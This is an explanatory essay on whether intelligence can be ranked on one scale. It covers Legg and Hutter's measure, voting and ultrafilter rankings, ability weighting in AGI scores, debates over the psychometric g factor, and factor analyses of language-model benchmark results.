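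If Alexander is right, real numbers can still put the agents in order. The series could score 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and the master 1. Real numbers can represent any total ordering of computable agents. This is because all possible programs can be listed, and Georg Cantor proved that the fractions alone can represent any ordering of things in a list. But the scores can't keep every significant gap at least a fixed size. His argument therefore counts against reading much into differences between scores, but not against ranking agents by them.

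Alexander proposes ordinals as one alternative. These continue counting past infinity, so after all the whole numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, and so on. A program that prints nothing can stand for 0, a program that prints that program for 1, and a program that prints the programs for all the whole numbers for ω. Alexander considers idealised agents that only prove theorems, and scores them by how far up the ordinals they can go using programs they know to be valid. An endless series of agents with rising scores can then fit below another agent without the gaps shrinking. But this measures what an agent knows rather than what it can achieve, and Alexander concedes that true intelligence is probably not a total ordering.

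### Letting environments vote

Alexander's other alternative, in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, compares agents without scoring them. Each environment counts as a vote for whichever agent earns more reward in it, however small the margin. In the example with three environments, B would win two votes to one in either language.

Majority voting can produce cycles, however. Suppose one environment ranks three agents A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A rule for producing an overall ranking should reasonably respect unanimous preferences and rank any two candidates based only on how the voters rank those two. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with finitely many voters and at least three candidates, any rule that meets both conditions makes one voter a dictator. Here, the dictator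 would be a single environment that determines how the agents' intelligence is ranked.

With infinitely many voters, a free ultrafilter avoids this problem by specifying which sets of environments are winning coalitions. For every set, either it or the set of all the other environments wins, but not both. Adding environments to a winning set leaves it winning, the overlap of two winning sets also wins, and no single environment wins alone. Alexander proves that such a rule puts all deterministic agents in one consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

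The rule also makes some theorems easier to prove. For example, if A beats A′ and B beats B′, then an agent that copies A or B depending on its first observation beats one that chooses between A′ and B′ in the same way. When Alexander wrote, it was an open question whether this holds for universal intelligence. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the voting method because its authors couldn't prove their results for Legg and Hutter's measure.

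Logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can give an explicit example of one. Different ultrafilters can rank the same agents differently, so one still has to choose an ultrafilter, just as Legg and Hutter's score requires choosing a reference machine. Alexander sees this as an advantage, since different choices might capture different kinds of intelligence. But if each environment has one vote, the votes of any finite number of environments make no difference. Alexander's ranking would therefore stay the same if we ignored every environment that anyone could ever use in a test, whereas Legg and Hutter's score depends almost entirely on the simplest environments.

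## The view that intelligence has no single scale

Legg and Hutter's score depends on the reference machine because the machine sets the weight of each environment. Even with only two tests, a ranking can depend on how they are weighted. In a note to *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob compares the December 2025 versions of Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro on FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems in several tiers of difficulty. One solved about 40 per cent of the problems in the first three tiers and 20 per cent in the hardest tier, while the other solved about 60 per cent and 5 per cent.

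If the two groups of problems count equally, the second model leads 32.5 to 30. If the hardest tier counts double, the first leads 26.7 to 23.3. The first model leads whenever the hardest tier has more than 4/7 of the weight, about 57 per cent.

Testing the models more thoroughly would give more accurate percentages, but it wouldn't show how much the hardest tier should count. A mathematician who wants help with research may give it nearly all the weight, and a schoolteacher hardly any. They can agree on every fact about the two models and still rank them differently. People who reject a single scale think most comparisons of intelligence are like this, with many more abilities to weigh. If no weighting is the right one, "more intelligent" is undefined for such a pair.

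### Abilities as voters

Combining abilities into an overall ranking is much like combining people's preferences into a collective choice. Hedden and Nebel treat each dimension of a concept as a voter who ranks the candidates. Arrow's theorem therefore applies to abilities as it does to environments. If a rule uses only each ability's ranking and meets Arrow's conditions, one ability dictates the overall ranking.

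Economists often avoid Arrow's result by also comparing how much better off each person would be. This at least compares amounts of the same thing, welfare. Hedden and Nebel think it is much harder to compare amounts of different things, such as how much someone knows and how much pleasure they feel. The comparison is harder still when those things are measured on different types of scale.

Suppose Dora can repeat back 8 digits and gives explanations that judges grade as fair, while Emil can repeat back 6 digits and gives good explanations. If fair counts as 2 and good as 3, multiplying the two scores gives Dora 16 and Emil 18. But the grades only have an order, so fair could equally well count as 5 and good as 6, and then Dora leads by 40 to 36. Khmelnitskaya's theorem shows that changing the formula doesn't solve the problem. It applies to rules that give the same ranking however we relabel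 the scales, always rank a candidate higher if it is better on every dimension, and never reverse a clear ranking because of a tiny change in the scores. If such a rule also meets the theorem's other conditions, it must ignore every dimension outside one group, even for breaking ties.

Yudkowsky said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which some pairs can't be ranked. Hedden and Nebel don't adopt this solution, because they are sympathetic to the orthodox view that comparisons like "more democratic than" are always complete. They also doubt that one dimension should always take priority, with the others used only to break ties. Under such a rule for intelligence, one extra digit of memory could outweigh any difference in reasoning.

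Hedden and Nebel instead reject the demand that relabelling must never matter. Suppose two people measure the same boxes, and all of the second person's numbers are twice as large. Either the second person thinks the boxes are twice as long, wide and tall, or they measured in half-inches instead of inches. A rule that uses only the numbers can't distinguish these cases, so it has to treat them alike. Hedden and Nebel recommend "minding our units", which means combining quantities, such as 8 digits, instead of bare numbers. A rule can then specify how many digits of memory the step from fair to good explanations is worth. Emil ranks higher if it is worth three digits, and Dora ranks higher if it is worth one. These rankings stay the same if the grades are relabelled 5 and 6.

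This seems a good answer to the theorem, but it doesn't settle which exchange rate to use. Hedden and Nebel allow that for some concepts it may be indeterminate which rule applies. If intelligence is one of those concepts, Dora is more intelligent than Emil at some acceptable rates and less intelligent at others, and there is no further fact about which of them is more intelligent overall.

### Rankings without units

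A weighted average also assumes that a ten-point gain represents the same improvement anywhere on a test's scale. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI capability has steps of equal size. If one person gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call them 50 per cent better. A score that is only loosely connected to ability can still be used to rank people, but the size of a gap between scores is meaningful only if the connection is extremely tight, as it is between a sprinter's time over 100 metres and their speed.

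Statistical methods can produce equal-looking steps, but they do so by assumption. The research group Epoch AI combines about 50 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, using the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 27 per cent, a model level with it scores 50 per cent, and a model two units above it scores 88 per cent. The second gap is therefore twice the first. If we assume a straight line instead of this curve, the gaps are 23 and 38 points, so the second is only 1.65 times the first. Lewis reports that a straight line with its ends cut off fits Epoch's data about as well as the curve does.

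He considers that a fairly minor problem, since most reasonable curves give a similar overall picture. He is more worried that the benchmarks change along with the models. In 2024, for example, developers began releasing models trained to reason at length, and benchmark designers released many new tests of reasoning. The index rose faster from that year on, perhaps because AI was improving faster or because the new tests suited the new models. Lewis says his evidence for the second explanation is far from conclusive.

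The evaluation group METR uses a measure with more natural units, a model's time horizon. This is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Vaintrob is more comfortable with this measure than with most benchmarks, because hours are real quantities. Lewis replies that hours of work are not units of capability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, reached 719 minutes. In minutes, that increase was larger than all previous progress in AI put together, but it was a gain of 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 doublings from one minute to 293.

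Lewis prefers something closer to doublings, because the time people need seems to grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them. But someone who pays for work by the hour could reasonably prefer minutes. The choice affects whether progress looks steady or explosive. Epoch's index rises roughly in a straight line while time horizons rise exponentially, and Lewis argues that the two graphs show essentially the same thing on different scales.

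He concludes that there is no good vertical axis for a graph of AI capability. He recommends replacing broad questions with specific ones, such as how AI has affected the number of security incidents, and regards economic indicators as the least bad general summary. He allows that a better theory might one day do for intelligence what thermodynamics did for temperature. Early thermometers had a similar problem, since mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently. His argument is strong against claims that one model is twice as capable as another, or that capability is accelerating, but it mostly doesn't undermine rankings.

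### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers disagreed in public about whether general intelligence exists at all. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, discussed the idea on *EP20* (2025) of the podcast The Information Bottleneck. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said people use the term for human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which humans play badly compared with machines because humans can't remember enough possible continuations. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in Paris in which he made the same point.

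Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. He called a system general if it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models both come close to this. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

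LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that they have confused universal intelligence with general intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence, in Hassabis's sense, to mean being able to adapt to any computable task with enough resources. They argue that people can do neither, because even if the brain could in principle compute anything, its limited memory, time and attention restrict it to a tiny fraction of possible problems.

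The fraction is certainly tiny. A rule that gives a yes or no answer to every combination of 30 switches has to cover about a billion cases, and most such rules have no description much shorter than a list of all the answers. No person could learn one, but no other system of limited size could learn most of them either, so this doesn't show that people are less general than, say, a chess program. Hassabis's definition, by contrast, treats any two systems that could eventually learn everything as equally general, even if one would need a week and the other a million years. Neither argument lets us rank actual minds by their generality.

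Goldfeder and colleagues also reject most existing definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They class Legg and Hutter's definition as unfeasible, because no system with finite resources could perform strongly in every computable environment. This seems a misreading, since Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure gives every agent a score and doesn't require any agent to do well everywhere. Goldfeder and colleagues object to definitions based on human abilities because those abilities aren't really general, which is largely a complaint about the word "general".

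They propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system with this kind of intelligence could adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They expect such systems to be specialised, because a system that devotes all its resources to folding proteins should do it better than one that also has to fold laundry. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure.

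Goldfeder and colleagues reject generality and instead measure how fast a system learns new tasks, but this measure also requires choosing how to weight the tasks. Suppose one system learns task A in 1 hour and task B in 100 hours, while a second system takes 10 and 20 hours. The second has the lower average time, 15 hours to 50.5. But if we compare ratios, the first ranks higher, because it learns task A ten times as fast and takes only five times as long on task B. Goldfeder and colleagues say that tasks outside the human range must have "utility", but they don't say what that means or how to decide which tasks matter most.

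### Ten abilities in one percentage

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, make the choice openly. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from many decades of human test results. Each of ten abilities contributes up to 10 per cent of the total:

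| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Different weights would give different totals. GPT-5 would score 66 per cent if the first three abilities counted double, and 49 per cent if speed and the two kinds of long-term memory counted double instead. The parts of each ability are also weighted. Recognising speech, for example, is worth 4 per cent of the total, while common sense is worth 2 per cent.

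Leaving an ability out of an intelligence score gives it a weight of zero. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from the older literature and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues exclude six physical or sensory ones. Hendrycks and colleagues left these out to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors or limbs. If those six had counted equally with the other ten and GPT-5 had scored zero on them, its total would have been 36 per cent.

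The choice of abilities is easier to defend than the weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists' theory fixed the ten areas in advance, so nobody can drop an ability after seeing that a system lacks it. It treats the weighting as a separate, later choice. Hendrycks and colleagues say they weighted the abilities equally to prioritize breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

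Adding up the scores also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) gives the example of a system that scores 90 per cent for speed and so gains 9 points towards AGI, even if it can't store any new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare the mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits poorly with a simple average. They warn that the total could be misleading and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

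Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten scores but changes how to average them:

average = ((1/n) Σ sᵢ^p)^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score for ability i, n is the number of abilities, and p controls how much strengths can offset weaknesses. For scores of 100 and 25, setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, 62.5, and setting it to −1 gives 40. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is 50. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58 per cent, its total in the first version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, to 24 per cent, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7.

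The choice of average can reverse a ranking even if the abilities keep equal weights. A system that scored 50 per cent on every ability would rank below GPT-5 by the ordinary average and far above it by Fourati's measure. Fourati's measure also depends heavily on how it treats zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. Replacing them with a thousandth of full marks would raise that to about 31 per cent. Fourati adds that GPT-5's overall score of 24 per cent on the measure is close to its results on a difficult reasoning benchmark, but percentages on different tests have no common unit, so the match is weak evidence that 24 is the better figure.

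### When the weights don't matter

Some comparisons don't depend on any of these choices. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities and equalled it on the other three. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. The dominant system has the higher total under any positive weights, because each ability adds to its lead or leaves it unchanged. Stretching part of a scale doesn't change which system scores higher on it, so the units don't matter either. People who want a single number can therefore reply that "more intelligent" has a clear meaning in such cases, and that any sensible index will rank the two systems correctly.

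The threshold for AGI has the same advantage. A system can reach 100 per cent only by scoring full marks on all ten abilities, whatever positive weights the abilities have. The weights affect only how far below the threshold a system appears to be.

When neither system dominates the other, people can sometimes agree on a ranking without agreeing on exact weights. For example, anyone who gives FrontierMath's hardest tier no more than half the weight will rank the second Gemini model higher. More generally, we could rank one system above another whenever the first scores higher under every weighting we consider reasonable, and leave the remaining pairs unranked. This would rank more pairs than dominance does, though people may disagree about which weightings are reasonable.

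Dominance becomes rarer as the list of abilities gets longer. If ten abilities varied independently and there were no ties, one system would dominate the other in only one pair out of 512. How common dominance is therefore depends on how strongly abilities rise and fall together and how finely we divide them. If GPT-4 were better than GPT-5 at even one narrow task, and we listed that task separately, GPT-5 would no longer dominate. In the extreme case, every computable environment counts separately, and Leike and Hutter proved that no agent then dominates any other.

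An index can also be useful without being exact. Lewis accepts that IQ predicts academic achievement and job performance reasonably well, although nobody has shown that its points mark equal differences in intelligence. Rough predictions require only that people or systems with higher scores tend to do better.

The *ADELE technical blog* argues that one to three underlying factors are too few to predict how models will do on new benchmarks or in actual use, and recommends measuring a moderate number of abilities chosen in advance. The blog is promoting its own method, but it has a point about individual tasks. An employer who wanted an assistant to remember last week's instructions would learn little from GPT-5's total score of 57 per cent, and much more from its score of zero for storing long-term memories.

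## Whether abilities rise and fall together: evidence from people and AI systems

Among people, mental abilities tend to rise and fall together. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* explains that people who score above average on a test of verbal reasoning tend to score above average on numerical reasoning too. Nearly all tests of mental ability correlate positively, however different they seem. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and it is one of the most replicated findings in psychology.

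The psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904 and explained it by a general factor, g. On his theory, a pupil's mark in each subject depends on g, on something specific to that subject, and on chance. The specific parts are unrelated, so only g makes marks in different subjects correlate. If English marks correlate with g at 0.8 and mathematics marks at 0.6, they should correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Among pupils with the same g, they shouldn't correlate at all.

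Spearman's own data came close to this, but larger and more varied data sets did not. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), doubts that anyone still seriously defends the theory in its original form. Psychologists responded by adding further factors. In the usual modern scheme, g is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning about new problems are below it, and narrow skills are at the bottom. (Hendrycks and colleagues took the ten abilities in their AGI score from a scheme of this kind.)

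According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in intelligence tests, and also predicts academic achievement, income and health. Shalizi puts the typical share at around a third. Psychologists disagree more about what g is. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* notes that Spearman thought of g as mental energy, while a later theory identifies it with mental speed.

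### What the percentage means

A figure like 56 per cent sounds like a discovery about the mind, but it is mostly the average correlation in another form. Suppose people take K tests, we rescale each test to have a variance of 1, and every pair of tests correlates at r. The total variance is then K. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of this variance as possible, when the squares of the weights add up to 1. The tests are all alike here, so each gets a weight of 1/√K. The variance of the weighted sum is 1 + (K − 1)r, and its share of the total is

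(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If every pair of eight tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 4.5/8, or 56 per cent, of the variance. Each of the other seven accounts for about 6 per cent. If the correlation is only 0.2, the first component still accounts for 30 per cent.

A common factor differs slightly from a component because it leaves out whatever a test doesn't share with the others. In the same example, a single common factor would account for 50 per cent of the total variance instead of 56. Some researchers report a factor's share of only the variance that the tests have in common, which gives a higher percentage.

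If all the correlations between tests are positive, the leading factor must algebraically correlate positively with every test. To show how little this requires, Shalizi generated random sets of positive correlations between five imaginary tests. A single factor described 47 per cent of the variance on average over a thousand repetitions. He also analysed ten attributes of cars, such as weight, price and horsepower. The leading factor was roughly the car's size, which summarises the data well but doesn't explain how cars come to have those attributes.

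### Many causes, one factor

In the 1910s Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear even if no general ability exists. Suppose the mind has 200 independent abilities, all equally important, and each test draws on a random 100 of them. Any two tests will share about 50 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. The first principal component of eight such tests accounts for about 56 per cent of the variance, just as it would if a single ability caused the correlations, even though on average fewer than one of the 200 abilities contributes to all eight tests.

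Shalizi simulated a larger version with 11 tests, 1,000 people and 2,766 independent abilities, of which 500 could contribute to more than one test. A single factor described 48 per cent of the variance, and the data passed a standard statistical check for having only one factor. When he repeated the simulation a thousand times with new assignments of abilities to tests, a single factor described 29 per cent of the variance on average. He doesn't offer the simulation as a realistic model of thought, and he thinks its biggest problem is that its data fit a single factor too well, since data from real intelligence tests fail the same check.

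Another explanation is that abilities help each other grow, which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) call mutualism in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. For example, a child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading then adds to the child's vocabulary. In a simplified version with two abilities, each ends up at its own natural level plus a quarter of the other's final level. Even if the two natural levels are uncorrelated and vary equally, the final levels correlate at 0.47. A general factor would therefore appear among adults without a single cause.

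The process overlap theory of Kovacs and Conway (2019) modifies Thomson's idea, in which tests draw on all abilities equally. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that, in the newer theory, tests draw more often on general processes, including the executive ones that direct attention, than on processes specific to one kind of task. For example, a word puzzle and a shape puzzle may need different knowledge, but both require keeping track of what one has already tried. This could explain why reasoning about new problems, which relies heavily on these general processes, is statistically almost indistinguishable from g.

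On all three accounts, g is a consequence of how people perform on tests, not the cause. It is similar to a share index, which rises when most companies do well. People can use the index to make predictions, but it doesn't make any company do well.

### Replies from defenders of g

The blogger Dalliard, in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, accepts Shalizi's algebra but accuses him of misstating key facts and omitting the best evidence for g. Shalizi argues that the positive manifold is partly circular, because psychologists accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with the old ones. In one of his random examples, dropping the worst-fitting test raised the leading factor's share from 56 to 68 per cent. But defenders of g point to research, cited in Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), in which independently constructed sets of tests produced general factors that correlated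 at more than 0.95. Such close agreement would be surprising if g were only a product of which tests psychologists kept.

This agreement is less surprising under Thomson's theory. In the example with 200 abilities, the total scores on two separate sets of 20 tests would correlate at about 0.95, because both sets would sample the same abilities fairly evenly. The agreement is good evidence that g is a stable way to rank people, but it doesn't show that g has a single cause.

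Some defenders of g also point out that it is heritable. Shalizi answers that Thomson's many abilities could each be heritable, which would make any weighted sum of them heritable too. The sum of a person's height and blood fat level, for example, is heritable, but nobody would call it a single trait.

A participant in the discussion *g a statistical myth* thinks that Shalizi and Dalliard are talking past each other, which seems right. Shalizi asks whether the correlations show that a single cause exists, and they don't. Someone choosing between job applicants may need to know only whether an IQ score predicts performance. Shalizi accepts that IQ scores have some predictive value and that a single underlying variable might exist, but he compares factor analysis to a stopped clock, which may happen to show the right time but gives no evidence of it.

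Other evidence could separate the theories. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that on Thomson's theory, the correlations would disappear if psychologists could construct tests that each measured only one thing. On the mutualism theory they would remain, because the abilities would have grown together. But such tests seem impossible to make. Researchers can also follow children over time to see whether those with larger vocabularies later improve faster at reasoning, as mutualism predicts. In his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi suggests looking at the shape of the data as well as the correlations. If one factor determined the scores on eight tests, everyone's scores would lie along a single line, apart from chance and test-specific effects. Thomson's model doesn't require this.

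### Factor studies of AI systems

Researchers have applied the same methods to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews the first two studies. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The benchmarks correlated at 0.56 on average, and the factors also correlated with each other. The three-factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards, which the researchers attributed to the small sample.

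In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the benchmark scores of 591 AI models. They first tried to group the benchmarks by the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. A statistical model with a general factor and one narrower factor fit better, and the general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. They thought the general factor was closer to achievement than to intelligence, because the benchmarks mostly test acquired knowledge.

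*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed results that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had collected for 156 models on ten benchmarks. It found a single factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variance and correlated at more than 0.76 with every benchmark. Kearns, Krakauer and Epoch AI, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, have analysed other collections of results. The percentages in the table are not all shares of the same quantity.

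| Study | Models | Largest factor or component | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 33% | Variance the tasks share |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 66% | All variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 72% | Variance the tasks share |
| Krakauer | 19 | 90% | All variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 75% | All variance |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | About 50% | All variance, with gaps filled in |

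The ADeLe Team attribute the disagreements to changing populations of models and narrow sets of benchmarks. They also point out that factor analysis detects only differences between models. If every model in a sample reads English perfectly, reading will not appear as a factor, even though every benchmark depends on it. Adding models with poor English would produce a reading factor, although the original models had not changed. The number of factors therefore depends on which models are tested and on which benchmarks, and it doesn't show how many abilities any one model has.

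### Is the factor just size?

Kearns argues that the dominant factor largely reflects a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The data cover 4,395 models on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. Size accounted for about 47 per cent of the differences between models on this factor.

Size clearly matters, but Kearns's own results suggest that this conclusion goes too far. Controlling for size lowers the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. By the formula above, the first component's share of the variance would fall from about 66 per cent to 51 per cent, so most of the positive manifold remains.

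Kearns also built a model of the scores that included size and related ability to scores by an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. In this model, two factors of similar importance replaced the dominant factor, accounting for 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variance. The S-shaped curve without size gave almost the same result, 41 and 37 per cent, so the change of curve seems to have split the dominant factor. The two factors can also correlate with each other, so a general factor could still underlie them.

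Kearns then tried to predict the best models' scores on a task left out of the analysis. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.16 for predictions from Kearns's factors, so the factors must contain information that size doesn't. But Kearns controlled only for the number of parameters. Models of the same size can differ greatly in how much data and computing their makers used to train them, and controlling for those too might remove more of the correlation.

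Size and a general ability also may not be competing explanations. Muscle helps explain why some people can lift, push and pull more than others, but that doesn't make strength an illusion. In the same way, a larger model might do better on many tasks because its size gives it a better general ability to find patterns. Size could also help with each task separately. Controlling for size can't distinguish these possibilities, because it removes the effect of size in both cases.

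### The rise and fall of one dimension

Release date raises a similar problem. Later models tend to be better at everything, so a sample of old and new models will have high correlations. Krakauer had complete results on five benchmarks for 19 models, and the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. When he removed the straight-line trend over time from each benchmark, the average correlation was 0.71 and the first component fell to 77 per cent, which is what the formula gives for five tests with that correlation. All ten correlations were still positive, so the improvement in newer models doesn't fully explain the general factor.

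Krakauer also grouped the models by release date. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent among the next seven, and 64 per cent among four models from September 2024 onwards. He links the fall to specialisation, including models that reason at length before answering.

The figure of 64 per cent is very weak evidence. Krakauer checked what chance alone would produce by shuffling the scores for the middle group of seven models, which destroyed any real correlation. The first component still reached about 64 per cent in one case out of twenty, and chance would produce such a figure more often with only four models. Krakauer accepts that the last period is too small for a statistical test. In every analysis large enough to test, the data supported only one component.

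A firmer comparison uses five benchmarks and two periods, with seven models in each. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92 to 77 per cent between the periods. Krakauer attributes this to real divergence between models, but the same fall could occur if the later models were closer together in general ability. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a general part with a variance of 9 and a specific part with a variance of 1. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.9, and the first component of five benchmarks accounts for 92 per cent of the variance. If the later models differ only half as much in general ability, the variance of the general part falls to 2.25. The correlation falls to 0.69 and the first component's share to 75 per cent, although no model has specialised. This explanation is at least plausible, because the average score rose from 59 to 80 per cent between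 the two periods, which left less room for good models to outscore the others.

Removing the first component from a set of test scores automatically produces negative correlations in what remains. If five tests all correlate equally, each model's remainders must add up to zero, so a high remainder on one test requires low remainders elsewhere, and the remainders of any two tests correlate at exactly −0.25. Krakauer finds negative correlations in seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks after removing the first component. He takes them as further signs of specialisation and concludes that models gain on some benchmarks at the expense of others. But his average correlation is −0.24, about what the removal would produce by itself if the benchmarks all correlated equally.

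Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlate positively, at 0.59, as do school arithmetic and writing code, at 0.53, but school arithmetic and graduate-level science correlate at −0.80. This suggests that models differ somewhat in whether they are better at hard reasoning or at routine procedures, though 19 models are too few to be sure.

### Epoch's index and its second dimension

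The Capabilities Index assumes a single dimension from the start, and Epoch AI uses it to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose one model took only an old benchmark and another took only a new one. If a third model scored 80 per cent on the old benchmark and 30 per cent on the new one, the new one is probably harder, so a good score on it should count for more. Many such overlaps place all the models and benchmarks on one scale.

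The assumption has some support. Epoch AI compared the order of models on pairs of benchmarks, using a subset of benchmarks with enough models in common, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. But Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates inflates these figures. One of its benchmarks includes models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank those in a similar order. Some pairs of benchmarks share as few as five models.

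Epoch also found a second component, of borderline statistical significance. Models score high on it if they do relatively well on benchmarks that involve carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively poorly on vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch calls the component "Claudiness". OpenAI's GPT-5 scored lowest. Epoch thinks the pattern reflects Anthropic's decision to focus on coding agents.

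Before this analysis, Epoch filled in missing scores using the results of the five most similar models. This tends to strengthen patterns already in the known scores, so the first component's share of about half may be somewhat too high.

### People and models on the same tests

The index works less well when it includes people as well as AI models. Most people do almost perfectly on some visual puzzles that are hard for many models, but little better than chance on graduate-level science questions that many models answer well. No single score can rank people above the models on the first test and below them on the second.

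In August 2026 researchers extended the index to four skills, which they named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. They also added groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On fluid intelligence they had probably passed average adults but not experts. The four-skill version predicted scores left out of the analysis much better than a one-skill version.

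The choice of these four skills is less certain. The researchers had only 6 per cent of the possible scores, about six for each model or group. Repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of skills, so the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that new releases usually improve on old ones. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The data therefore support comparing people and models on more than one dimension, but they don't establish how many or which ones.

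Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar contrast in how people and models fail. In one test, the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes and has to avoid reopening boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people scored 0.88 out of 1 on a hard version with pictures. They had trouble remembering their earlier moves, and did almost perfectly when they could see a record of them. The models always had this record but had trouble using it, and several scored close to zero.

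Another test used pattern-completion puzzles. People did much better with shapes than with letters and symbols, while the models tended to do better with symbols. The models' scores on the shape version correlated only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. At most ten models took the test, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that the positive manifold among AI systems may depend partly on which benchmarks researchers choose.

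### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis also measures how often a model guesses instead of saying it doesn't know, which most benchmark scores leave out. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guesses, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly.

Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the other 400, the first model answers 240 (60 per cent) wrongly. The second answers 40 (10 per cent) wrongly and responds "I don't know" to the remaining 360. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would score them the same.

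The difference can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the model that guesses more often gets 600 questions right and the cautious one gets 550. The first leads if wrong answers are not penalized. If each wrong answer cancels out a right one, the first scores 360 and the second 505.

The guessing rate may be more a policy than an ability, and developers can change it by rewarding or penalising guesses in training. Someone choosing a model to look up medical facts would still want to know the rate, and couldn't work it out from a score that counts only correct answers.

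### Separating a shared cause from shared training

Epoch describes two explanations for why one dimension captures so much of the variance between models. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated, and improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities at once.

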